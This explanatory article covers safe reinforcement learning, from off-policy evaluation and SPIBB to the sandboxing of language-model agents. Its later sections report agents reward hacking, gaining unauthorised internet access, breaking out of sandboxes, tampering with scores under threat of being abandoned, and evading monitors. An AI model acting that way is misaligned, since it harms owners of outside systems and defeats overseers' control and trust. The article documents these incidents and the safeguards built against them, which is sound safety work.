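Suppose the company plans 1,000 live trials (N), each failure causes €5,000 of damage (D), and each month of waiting costs €20,000 (C). If a month of simulation cuts the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, it prevents nine failures on average, or €45,000 of damage. That is more than the month costs, so the company should wait. If a second month would only halve the rate again, the company should start the trials, because waiting would prevent just €2,500 of damage on average.

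Waiting can also pay even if it doesn't make the robot safer. Suppose the trials would earn €30,000, but there is an even chance of a hidden fault that would cause €50,000 of damage. Starting now earns €5,000 on average. If the company could first find out whether the robot is faulty, and cancel the trials if it is, it would earn €15,000 on average, so the information is worth up to €10,000.

The answer changes if a single failure ends the project. Let the project be worth V if all N trials succeed and nothing otherwise. The company should then wait if

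[(1 − q)ᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ] V > C

Over 1,000 trials, the chance of no failure is 37% at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and 99% at a rate of 1 in 100,000. If V is €1 million, that improvement is worth about €620,000, enough to justify 31 months of delay. If failures are repairable, the same improvement would save less than €5,000, not enough to justify even one month of delay.

Looking only one month ahead can mislead the company when a single failure would end the project. Halving a failure rate of 1 in 100 trials raises the chance of completing 1,000 trials from 0.004% to 0.7%. That gain is too small to justify a month's delay, but starting now would almost certainly fail. The company has to compare complete plans, including longer delays, fewer trials and giving up. It also has to count any harm to other people, which the value of its own project leaves out.

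### What simulators and records leave out

In practice nobody knows p or q. A simulator can run millions of trials without damage, but it measures the failure rate only in the simulated world. Suppose a robot completes 100,000 simulated deliveries without a failure, all on dry floors. If 1% of real deliveries cross a wet floor and the robot fails in a tenth of those, its real failure rate is at least 1 in 1,000. More simulated deliveries on dry floors would not reveal these failures.

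Training can widen the gap between simulation and reality because it searches for whatever behaviour earns the most reward in the simulator. If the simulated tires grip too well, the policy that corners fastest will look best, but it will also rely most on that error. Engineers often vary friction, weight and sensor delays between simulated runs so that the policy depends less on exact values, though this doesn't help with hazards they never included. They can also run a trusted controller in the simulator and in reality and compare the results, but a match is evidence that the simulator is accurate only in the situations that controller encounters.

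Records of a real system reflect real physics, but they cover only what the old policy did. If it took a certain action 1% of the time, a log of 100 decisions has a 37% chance of not containing it. The log would then look the same whether the action was harmless or disastrous. *On Minimax Optimal Offline Policy Evaluation* (2014) uses the probability of such a gap to derive a minimum error that no evaluation method can avoid in every environment.

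### Evaluating a policy without running it

Off-policy evaluation uses data from an old policy to estimate how well a new one would do. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents a way to calculate a lower bound on the new policy's average return at a chosen confidence level.

Their method first scales each recorded return R to lie between 0 and 1, then multiplies it by a weight:

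X = R × product over all steps of [π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)]

Suppose the old policy shows a visitor advertisement A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, while the new policy would show each with probability 0.5. A visit with A gets a weight of 0.625 and a visit with B gets 2.5. These weights correct for the shortage of visits with B, so the average of the weighted returns is an unbiased estimate of the new policy's return.

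The weights multiply over a run, so the estimate is very noisy. After 20 decisions that all favoured B, the weight in this example would be about 91 million. In a test on a simulated car that has to climb a hill, the average of X over 100,000 runs was 0.191 and the largest value was about 316, but values above a billion were possible. A standard formula, which subtracts a margin proportional to the largest possible value, gave a lower bound of −5.8 million for a quantity that can't be negative.

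Thomas and colleagues therefore replace every value above a threshold c with c. Since this can only lower the average, a lower bound on the new average is also a lower bound on the original one. If Y stands for the capped values, the bound is

mean of Y − 7c ln(2/δ) / [3(n − 1)] − √[2 · variance of Y · ln(2/δ) / n]

where n is the number of runs and 1 − δ the level of confidence. A low c makes the middle term small but discards more of the return. The method uses a twentieth of the runs to choose c and the rest to calculate the bound. For the car, the best c was around 100, and the bound at 95% confidence was 0.154.

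The researchers also tested the method on advertising, with a simulator fitted to data from a large company's website. The old policy earned about 0.0765 clicks per visitor over 20 decisions, and the new one about 0.086. Showing with 95% confidence that the new policy was better took data from 2 million visitors, and even then the lower bound on its clicks per visitor was only 0.077. With 5 million visitors, the bound rose to 0.0803. The website had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day, so it could collect that much data within weeks. A robot that performs 20 tasks an hour would have to work continuously for more than 11 years to record 2 million tasks.

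*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) reports that bounds based on learned models of the environment need far less data, but their confidence level is only approximate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes another way to reduce the noise, dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights, but this introduces some bias.

If the new policy takes an action that the old one never took, the data contain no runs with that action. The method in effect gives those runs a return of zero, so the bound may be too low, but it remains valid as long as zero is the worst possible return. If engineers used the same weights to estimate the number of accidents, the missing runs would count as having no accidents, and the new policy would look safer than it is. Like a limit on average cost, the bound doesn't rule out an occasional disaster.

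Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned this kind of bound into a rule for releasing policies. The user chooses a minimum performance and an acceptable probability of error, and the algorithm keeps the chance of returning a policy below that minimum within that probability. A stricter designer could calculate an upper bound for the old policy, as *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) describes, and require the new policy's lower bound to exceed it.

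A 95% confidence test is less reliable when developers evaluate many candidate policies and pick the best. If 20 candidates are all worse than the old policy and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (2021) explains that a confidence interval proved for one fixed policy doesn't automatically hold for all possible policies. Developers can avoid this problem by testing the chosen candidate on data they didn't use to choose it.

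### Changing a policy only where there is enough data

Developers can also restrict the search for a new policy from the start. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) introduced SPIBB, which keeps the old policy's behaviour wherever there is too little data to justify a change. SOOPER's trusted prior plays a similar role, but SPIBB decides where to use the old behaviour before the new policy runs.

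SPIBB counts how often each action occurs in each state in the log and marks the state-action pairs that occur fewer than N_min times. It also builds a model of the environment from the log and uses it to estimate the value of each action. In each state, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for every marked action and gives the remaining probability to the unmarked action with the highest estimated value. SPIBB then recalculates the values under the new policy and repeats the update until the policy stops changing.

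The table shows one such step for a robot in a single state, with N_min at 10.

| Action | Old probability | Times in the log | Estimated return | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 50% | 100 | 0.6 | 0% |
| Keep speed | 46% | 92 | 0.7 | 96% |
| Speed up | 4% | 8 | 0.9 | 4% |

Ordinary learning from the log would choose to speed up every time, based on eight examples. If speeding up causes a crash half the time, a log with one attempt has a 50% chance of showing no crashes, while a log with ten attempts has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance.

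Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the new policy's return is no more than ζ below the old policy's, where

ζ = [4V_max / (1 − γ)] √[(2 / N_min) ln(2SA · 2ˢ / δ)] − estimated improvement

Here S is the number of states, A the number of actions and V_max the largest possible return. The guarantee is very weak at practical settings. One of the paper's tests used a grid with 25 cells, four actions, γ = 0.95 and returns between 0 and 1. With N_min at 20 and δ at 5%, the first term is about 128, so the formula guarantees nothing. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 33 million examples of each action in each cell.

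The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. The researchers generated random logs, trained a policy on each and compared the results over 100,000 repetitions. In the grid, ordinary learning beat the old policy on average, but its worst 1% of runs were catastrophic, sometimes even with large logs. With a high enough N_min, SPIBB's worst runs were about as good as the old policy or better. A neural-network version of SPIBB learned to steer a simulated helicopter using 10,000 to 30,000 recorded steps. It beat the old policy on average, and with N_min at 8 or more it also did so in the worst 10% of runs. An ordinary deep Q-network did worse than the old policy on average.

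SPIBB can be too cautious when the old policy is poor and the log is small. It also preserves the old policy's rare actions, including harmful ones. A variant that can reduce the probability of those actions did better in most tests, but SPIBB's safety proof doesn't cover it. The follow-up method in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) improved average performance and safety over SPIBB in that paper's tests.

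### How many clean trials are enough

Whatever the evidence from simulators and logs, developers may want direct proof that failures are rare. If a policy fails with probability p, the chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that p is below 1 in 1,000, that chance must be at most 5% for a policy that fails exactly once in 1,000 trials:

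0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n = 2,995

If one failure occurs, the developers need about 4,740 trials in total to make the same claim. Even a policy ten times safer than required, with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. The average returns that CISR's teacher uses to switch interventions are a much weaker test, since they can be high after too few episodes to measure rare failures.

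Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure. For the company whose project ends at the first failure, running this test live would be much riskier than the planned 1,000 trials. A robot with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 would have a 99% chance of completing the planned trials without a failure, but only a 5% chance of completing the test. The company would need other evidence, or trials with lower stakes, for example at a speed too low to do serious damage.

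The trials also have to be independent and typical of later use. If a robot makes 3,000 deliveries on the same dry day, they test its motor many times but sample only one day's weather.

### Why the evidence expires

The 2,995 trials are evidence about one fixed policy. If an update changes what the robot does in 2% of episodes, the failure rate could rise by up to 2 percentage points, because all of those episodes could end in failure. An agent that updates its policy every 1,000 trials never keeps one version long enough to complete the test. Developers can instead freeze the policy in use, train a copy on the data it collects, and test the copy before releasing it. Asking a mentor can reduce the risk in the meantime, but a changed policy still needs its own test.

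Experiments on agents that learn from a log and then keep learning by acting show how much an update can matter. *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) compared 63 combinations of task, data and training method. In 32 of them, the policy trained on the log was better than the recorded behaviour. The table gives averages for those 32, on a scale where 1 is roughly expert performance.

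| Further training | Deepest drop in the first 50,000 steps | Best gain within 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online learning | 0.352 | 0.433 |
| Collecting 5,000 steps before the first update | 0.328 | 0.471 |
| Replaying the old data | 0.293 | 0.421 |
| Keeping the cautious penalties from offline training | 0.162 | 0.319 |
| Keeping both the penalties and the old data | 0.072 | 0.270 |

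The combination that lost least at the start also gained least in the long run. Results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.344 for the drop under ordinary learning, so a small average drop doesn't rule out a large one in a particular task. In the runs that Li and colleagues examined more closely, the agent's value estimates for the old data became much less accurate when it stopped training on those data.

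*SMAC* (2026) offers a geometric explanation. In tasks where performance initially dropped, changing a network's weights in a straight line from the offline solution to the later online one also lowered performance along the way. Gradual training may pass through a similar region of low reward. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) identifies another cause in agents that no longer have the old data. An agent that keeps imitating its own recent behaviour loses the variety it learned from the log. Freezing the part of the agent that had learned to imitate the log considerably improved further training in seven groups of tasks.

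The drop is usually temporary in a simulator. In 24 runs with a running and a hopping robot, *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that performance returned to its starting level after a median of 12,000 steps and a maximum of 38,000. At 20 steps per second, that would be ten minutes of worse control, or about half an hour in the slowest case. The paper suggests keeping the offline policy as a fallback or delaying aggressive updates.

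### Generating the situations to test

Random trials may spend most of their time in clearly safe situations. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* describes a way to concentrate training where safety is uncertain. After ordinary training, the researchers record 1,000 runs and label each as safe or unsafe. A network compresses images of the states into short lists of numbers, and the method draws a strict and a generous boundary around the safe region. It then looks for states between the two boundaries, finds starting positions that led to similar states, and continues training from there.

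The researchers tested this on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, and on a cart that balances a pole. The table gives lower and upper bounds on the probability of breaking a safety rule, at a stated confidence of 99.9%.

| Training | Ant | Cart and pole |
|---|---|---|
| Before the second stage | 11% to 41% | 21% to 48% |
| More ordinary PPO | 20% to 45% | 21% to 43% |
| Curriculum with adversarial disturbances | 9% to 24% | 10% to 19% |
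| Generated scenarios | 9% to 18% | 10% to 15% |

The generated scenarios gave the narrowest bounds in both tasks, but the formula for the bounds seems too optimistic. For a boundary with one adjustable number and no observed violations, the formula gives an upper limit of zero after any number of runs, while the theorem it is supposed to follow from gives about 0.7% after 1,000 runs. The guarantee also assumes that the runs used to calculate it are typical of those in deployment.

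Even if the bounds are right, a violation rate of at least 9% means an average of at least 90 violations in 1,000 runs. If each violation did as much damage as a failure of the warehouse robot, a month of further work that halved the rate would prevent at least €225,000 of damage in 1,000 trials, far more than the €20,000 cost of waiting.

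## Training language-model agents that can reach real systems

A language-model agent acts through tools that let it run commands, edit files and send requests to other programs. The same command may act on a practice copy or on a stranger's server, depending on which system the tool is connected to. An agent can therefore begin a live trial without anyone noticing, whereas engineers know when a robot's live trials begin because someone has to take it out of the simulator.

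Training makes stray actions likely because the agent tries so many things. Developers therefore run agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to contain mistakes. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform DeepSeek uses for this. One unit of about 160 machines runs up to 380,000 sandboxes at once and serves around 3 million a day, so an event that occurs in one sandbox in a million happens about three times a day.

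Training can also make a rare action common. Suppose an agent attempts a task eight times. Seven attempts fail, and the other succeeds by getting the answer from a system the agent had no permission to use. If the grading program checks only the answer, GRPO gives the successful attempt a large advantage, so the update makes the unauthorised access more likely.

### Four stages of access

Developers usually widen an agent's access in stages. The names vary, but for an agent that handles refunds in an online shop, the sequence might look like this:

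| Stage | What the agent can reach | What it may do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mock services | A program that imitates the shop's replies | Anything | The real shop may reply differently |
| Isolated copy | The shop's software with invented customers | Anything inside the copy | The agent may get out |
| Restricted staging | A few approved services, through test accounts | Read approved data, change test data, draft real refunds | An approved service may lead further than expected |
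| Live use | Real customers and money | Pay refunds up to a limit | Mistakes affect people |

In the last two stages, a person should approve any irreversible action before the agent takes it. An agent that is still learning should also be retested after each important update.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the process into research in sandboxes, internal deployment and external deployment. The Chinese news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI's frontier models now train without live internet access. Once a model enters internal use, employees can give it access to the wider internet, the company's code and its Slack messages, so the risk rises before any customer uses the model.

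### Inside DeepSeek's sandboxes

A researcher who requests a sandbox from DSec specifies its memory, lifetime and network rules. In one example, the rules let the agent download packages from the main Python package site but not from the main JavaScript one.

The researcher also chooses how strongly to isolate the agent. Short coding exercises run in containers that the platform has already started. Most software tasks get their own container, which shares the kernel (the core of the operating system) with everything else on the machine. A microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel, gives stronger protection and so suits security tasks. A full virtual machine can run a complete system such as Android.

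Stronger isolation takes more hardware. One machine can hold up to 3,200 containers but only 800 microVMs. Running all 380,000 sandboxes as microVMs would take at least 475 machines, about three times as many as the unit has. This gives developers a reason to use weaker isolation for tasks that look harmless, and in DSec the person who requests the sandbox makes that judgement.

Huang and colleagues treat all the code an agent runs as untrusted. The training servers are on a separate network and communicate with the sandboxes only through a controlled gateway. This protects the training program, but the safety of outside systems depends on each task's network rules.

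### What isolation leaves open

Even a perfectly sealed sandbox can contain things an agent shouldn't touch. DSec's training program calculates rewards partly from test results produced inside the sandbox. An agent that can alter the tests may earn the reward without fixing the software, which researchers call reward hacking.

In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied harm that the reward doesn't require. They trained eight small models on ordinary programming problems and ran the code the models wrote. They also told the models, for example, that a file recorded their accuracy and that developers might abandon a model that did badly. Automated checks looked for ten kinds of harm. Six involved tampering with files, such as recorded scores or saved models, and three involved using up the computer's resources. Only one, sending data out, needed a network, so the other nine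 would still be possible without internet access.

When the prompt gave only background information, with no hint of what to do, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote harmful code in 74.4% of training runs. The other seven models did so in 3.3% to 29.2%. A run counted as harmful if it contained even one harmful answer, so if each run had 10,000 answers, one harmful answer in every 7,300 would produce the 74.4% figure. The researchers also wrote the prompts to give the models a motive, so the results don't show how often models write harmful code in ordinary training. They do suggest that developers should keep scores, graders and saved models out of the agent's reach, even in a sandbox with no internet connection.

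### Incidents in training and in evaluation

Many of the serious incidents of 2026 happened during evaluations, when developers test a model without updating it. An agent can do as much damage in an evaluation as in training, but without an update it doesn't become more likely to repeat the action. OpenAI says its July incident happened during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributes the incidents the company disclosed in July to evaluations, but describes problems in training as well.

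| Date in 2026 | Developer | Setting | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Training | Claude Mythos Preview showed signs of reward hacking |
| July | OpenAI | Evaluation | Models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models |
| Disclosed 30 July | Anthropic | Evaluation | Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems in three incidents |
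| 20 September | OpenAI | Training | A research model gained limited internet access |

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a version of the model saved before the behaviour appeared. An action in an outside system cannot be undone this way.

Training can still influence what a model does in an evaluation. To test this, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of the company's own training environments in which cheating was possible. An environment is a task together with its files, tools and grader. The researchers then tested the model in simulated security exercises, where another language model wrote the reply to every command. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated outside systems. The same model before this training and several public Claude models did not go as far.

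This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can make a model more willing to do harm elsewhere. However, the experiment used an unusual concentration of flawed tasks, and Anthropic doesn't claim that such tasks were the only cause of the July incidents.

### OpenAI's two pauses

On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. A month later, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it was slowing down further because of the July incident and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" threshold for cyberattack ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

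OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also stopped its frontier models from working on research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed these jobs one by one and let them resume if they met new isolation requirements. OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement run until smaller runs and tests provided more evidence about the model's behaviour and the safeguards. It restarted that run on 28 August, as it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026).

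OpenAI also expanded its monitoring to all reinforcement training and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools. It aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An agent that runs a command every ten seconds could run 360 commands in that hour. This monitoring limits how long an incident lasts but may not prevent the first harmful action.

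The August measures did not prevent the September incident, which happened 33 days after OpenAI described them. This time OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026) that the company would resume only when confident that additional safeguards were in place.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. Before that, according to the company's account quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, teams of agents tried to break out of its research environments and found previously unknown weaknesses, some of which let them reach the live internet. OpenAI said it then repaired the software, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also said it had found no route to the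 internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

These findings strongly support the pause, because without it OpenAI would have kept training its most capable agents in environments that agents could escape from. By November, OpenAI also had a control system that can stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of a stop command, though a person or another program still has to notice the problem and give the command.

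### What Anthropic suspended

After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused outside organisations' cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. For several weeks it also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models, although the incidents had not happened in training. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, an outside commentary, argues that pausing the environments was plausibly much more expensive than pausing the evaluations, and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI came close to stopping all its work.

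For evaluations, Anthropic built a classifier that checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. The classifier is therefore a kind of shield and, unlike OpenAI's alerts, can prevent the first harmful action, provided it detects that action.

Using such a classifier in training is harder because the agent can learn from the classifier's responses. If every detected attempt lowers the reward, the agent may learn to avoid the action or to carry it out in a way the classifier misses. Anthropic therefore modified the training version to avoid rewarding evasion. Most reinforcement training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments still needed a manual review and others an updated classifier.

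Anthropic had already set stricter conditions for its training environments in April. New environments were arriving faster than the company could check them, so it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. A flagged environment could return only after being fixed and passing a new review. This condition is easier to check than a general promise to be confident in the safeguards, but it still relies on good judgement, since reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

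Anthropic announced on 30 November that it was postponing pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (Business Standard, *Is AI development outpacing human control?*). Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller research runs continue, and Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence*, 2026). During pretraining, a model learns from existing text and takes no exploratory actions, so the delay doesn't make current agent training safer. It does give Anthropic more time to prepare before a more capable model starts using tools.

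### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI and Anthropic mostly paused after something had gone wrong. A safety case, long used in safety-critical industries, would require developers to argue for safety beforehand. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the second pause, applied the idea to training. It argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

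Developers who claim that an agent can't reach the internet during a training run could support the claim with a check of the network settings and a report from agents that tried to escape. But if the run continues for another month, the finished agent may be better at escaping than the agents tested. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends repeating such tests with versions of the model saved during training. It also recommends keeping records that an agent can't alter, and not showing a model's written reasoning to automatic graders, because the model might learn to hide suspicious reasoning if graders penalised it.

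Under the guidelines, several senior managers would review the argument, and each could veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically. Three reviewers who each caught 60% of flaws would together catch 94% if their mistakes were independent. But they would read the same evidence from the same team, so they would probably miss some of the same flaws.

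OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Such behaviour also makes it harder to justify a large training run with results from small ones. The guidelines cover only reinforcement training, so an agent that passes would need a separate assessment before employees or customers use it.

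### What sandboxes fail to teach

An agent kept in a sandbox may not learn to avoid mistakes that the sandbox doesn't reproduce. For example, the shop's real payment service might sometimes pay a refund but fail to send a confirmation. An agent that retries would then pay twice, but if the mock service always confirms, this never happens in training. If one confirmation in 200 went missing, the agent would make about five double payments in its first 1,000 live refunds.

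OpenAI had a similar experience with a model trained for long tasks, which failed during limited use by its own staff in ways that earlier evaluations had missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company paused access, built new evaluations and monitoring from these failures, and then restored limited access. This supports a small live stage after the sandbox, but only with close monitoring and a quick way to stop the agent.

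An agent used to simulations may also treat the real world as another simulation. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed, evaluators had told the models they had no internet access when they did. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic now recommends instructions such as "You should not access the internet" instead of claims about the environment, because an instruction still applies when a misconfigured sandbox makes such a claim false.

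### What delay costs and who can check

OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. It has said that the September pause set it back against competitors, but it hasn't given a figure, so nobody outside the company can compare that setback with the damage the pause avoided. OpenAI has called for common industry standards so that companies that take longer to test their systems don't fall behind. Without such standards, a developer that waits bears the whole competitive disadvantage, while much of the benefit goes to people whose systems its agents might otherwise have damaged.

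The developers themselves decided when they had met the conditions for resuming. OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had restarted training three weeks earlier, so outsiders had no chance to examine the evidence beforehand. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports on a separate pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety. The reviewers found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

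Anthropic said in August that it planned to work with METR on an independent review of its own incidents. A review after an incident can correct a company's account but can't stop a run that shouldn't have resumed. Amodei's November proposals would require risk assessments before each new training run and give independent assessors the same access as employees. The assessors could then watch engineers repeat an escape test after a repair, instead of relying on the company's word that the repair worked. They would still need the authority to delay a run, or to report to someone who has it.
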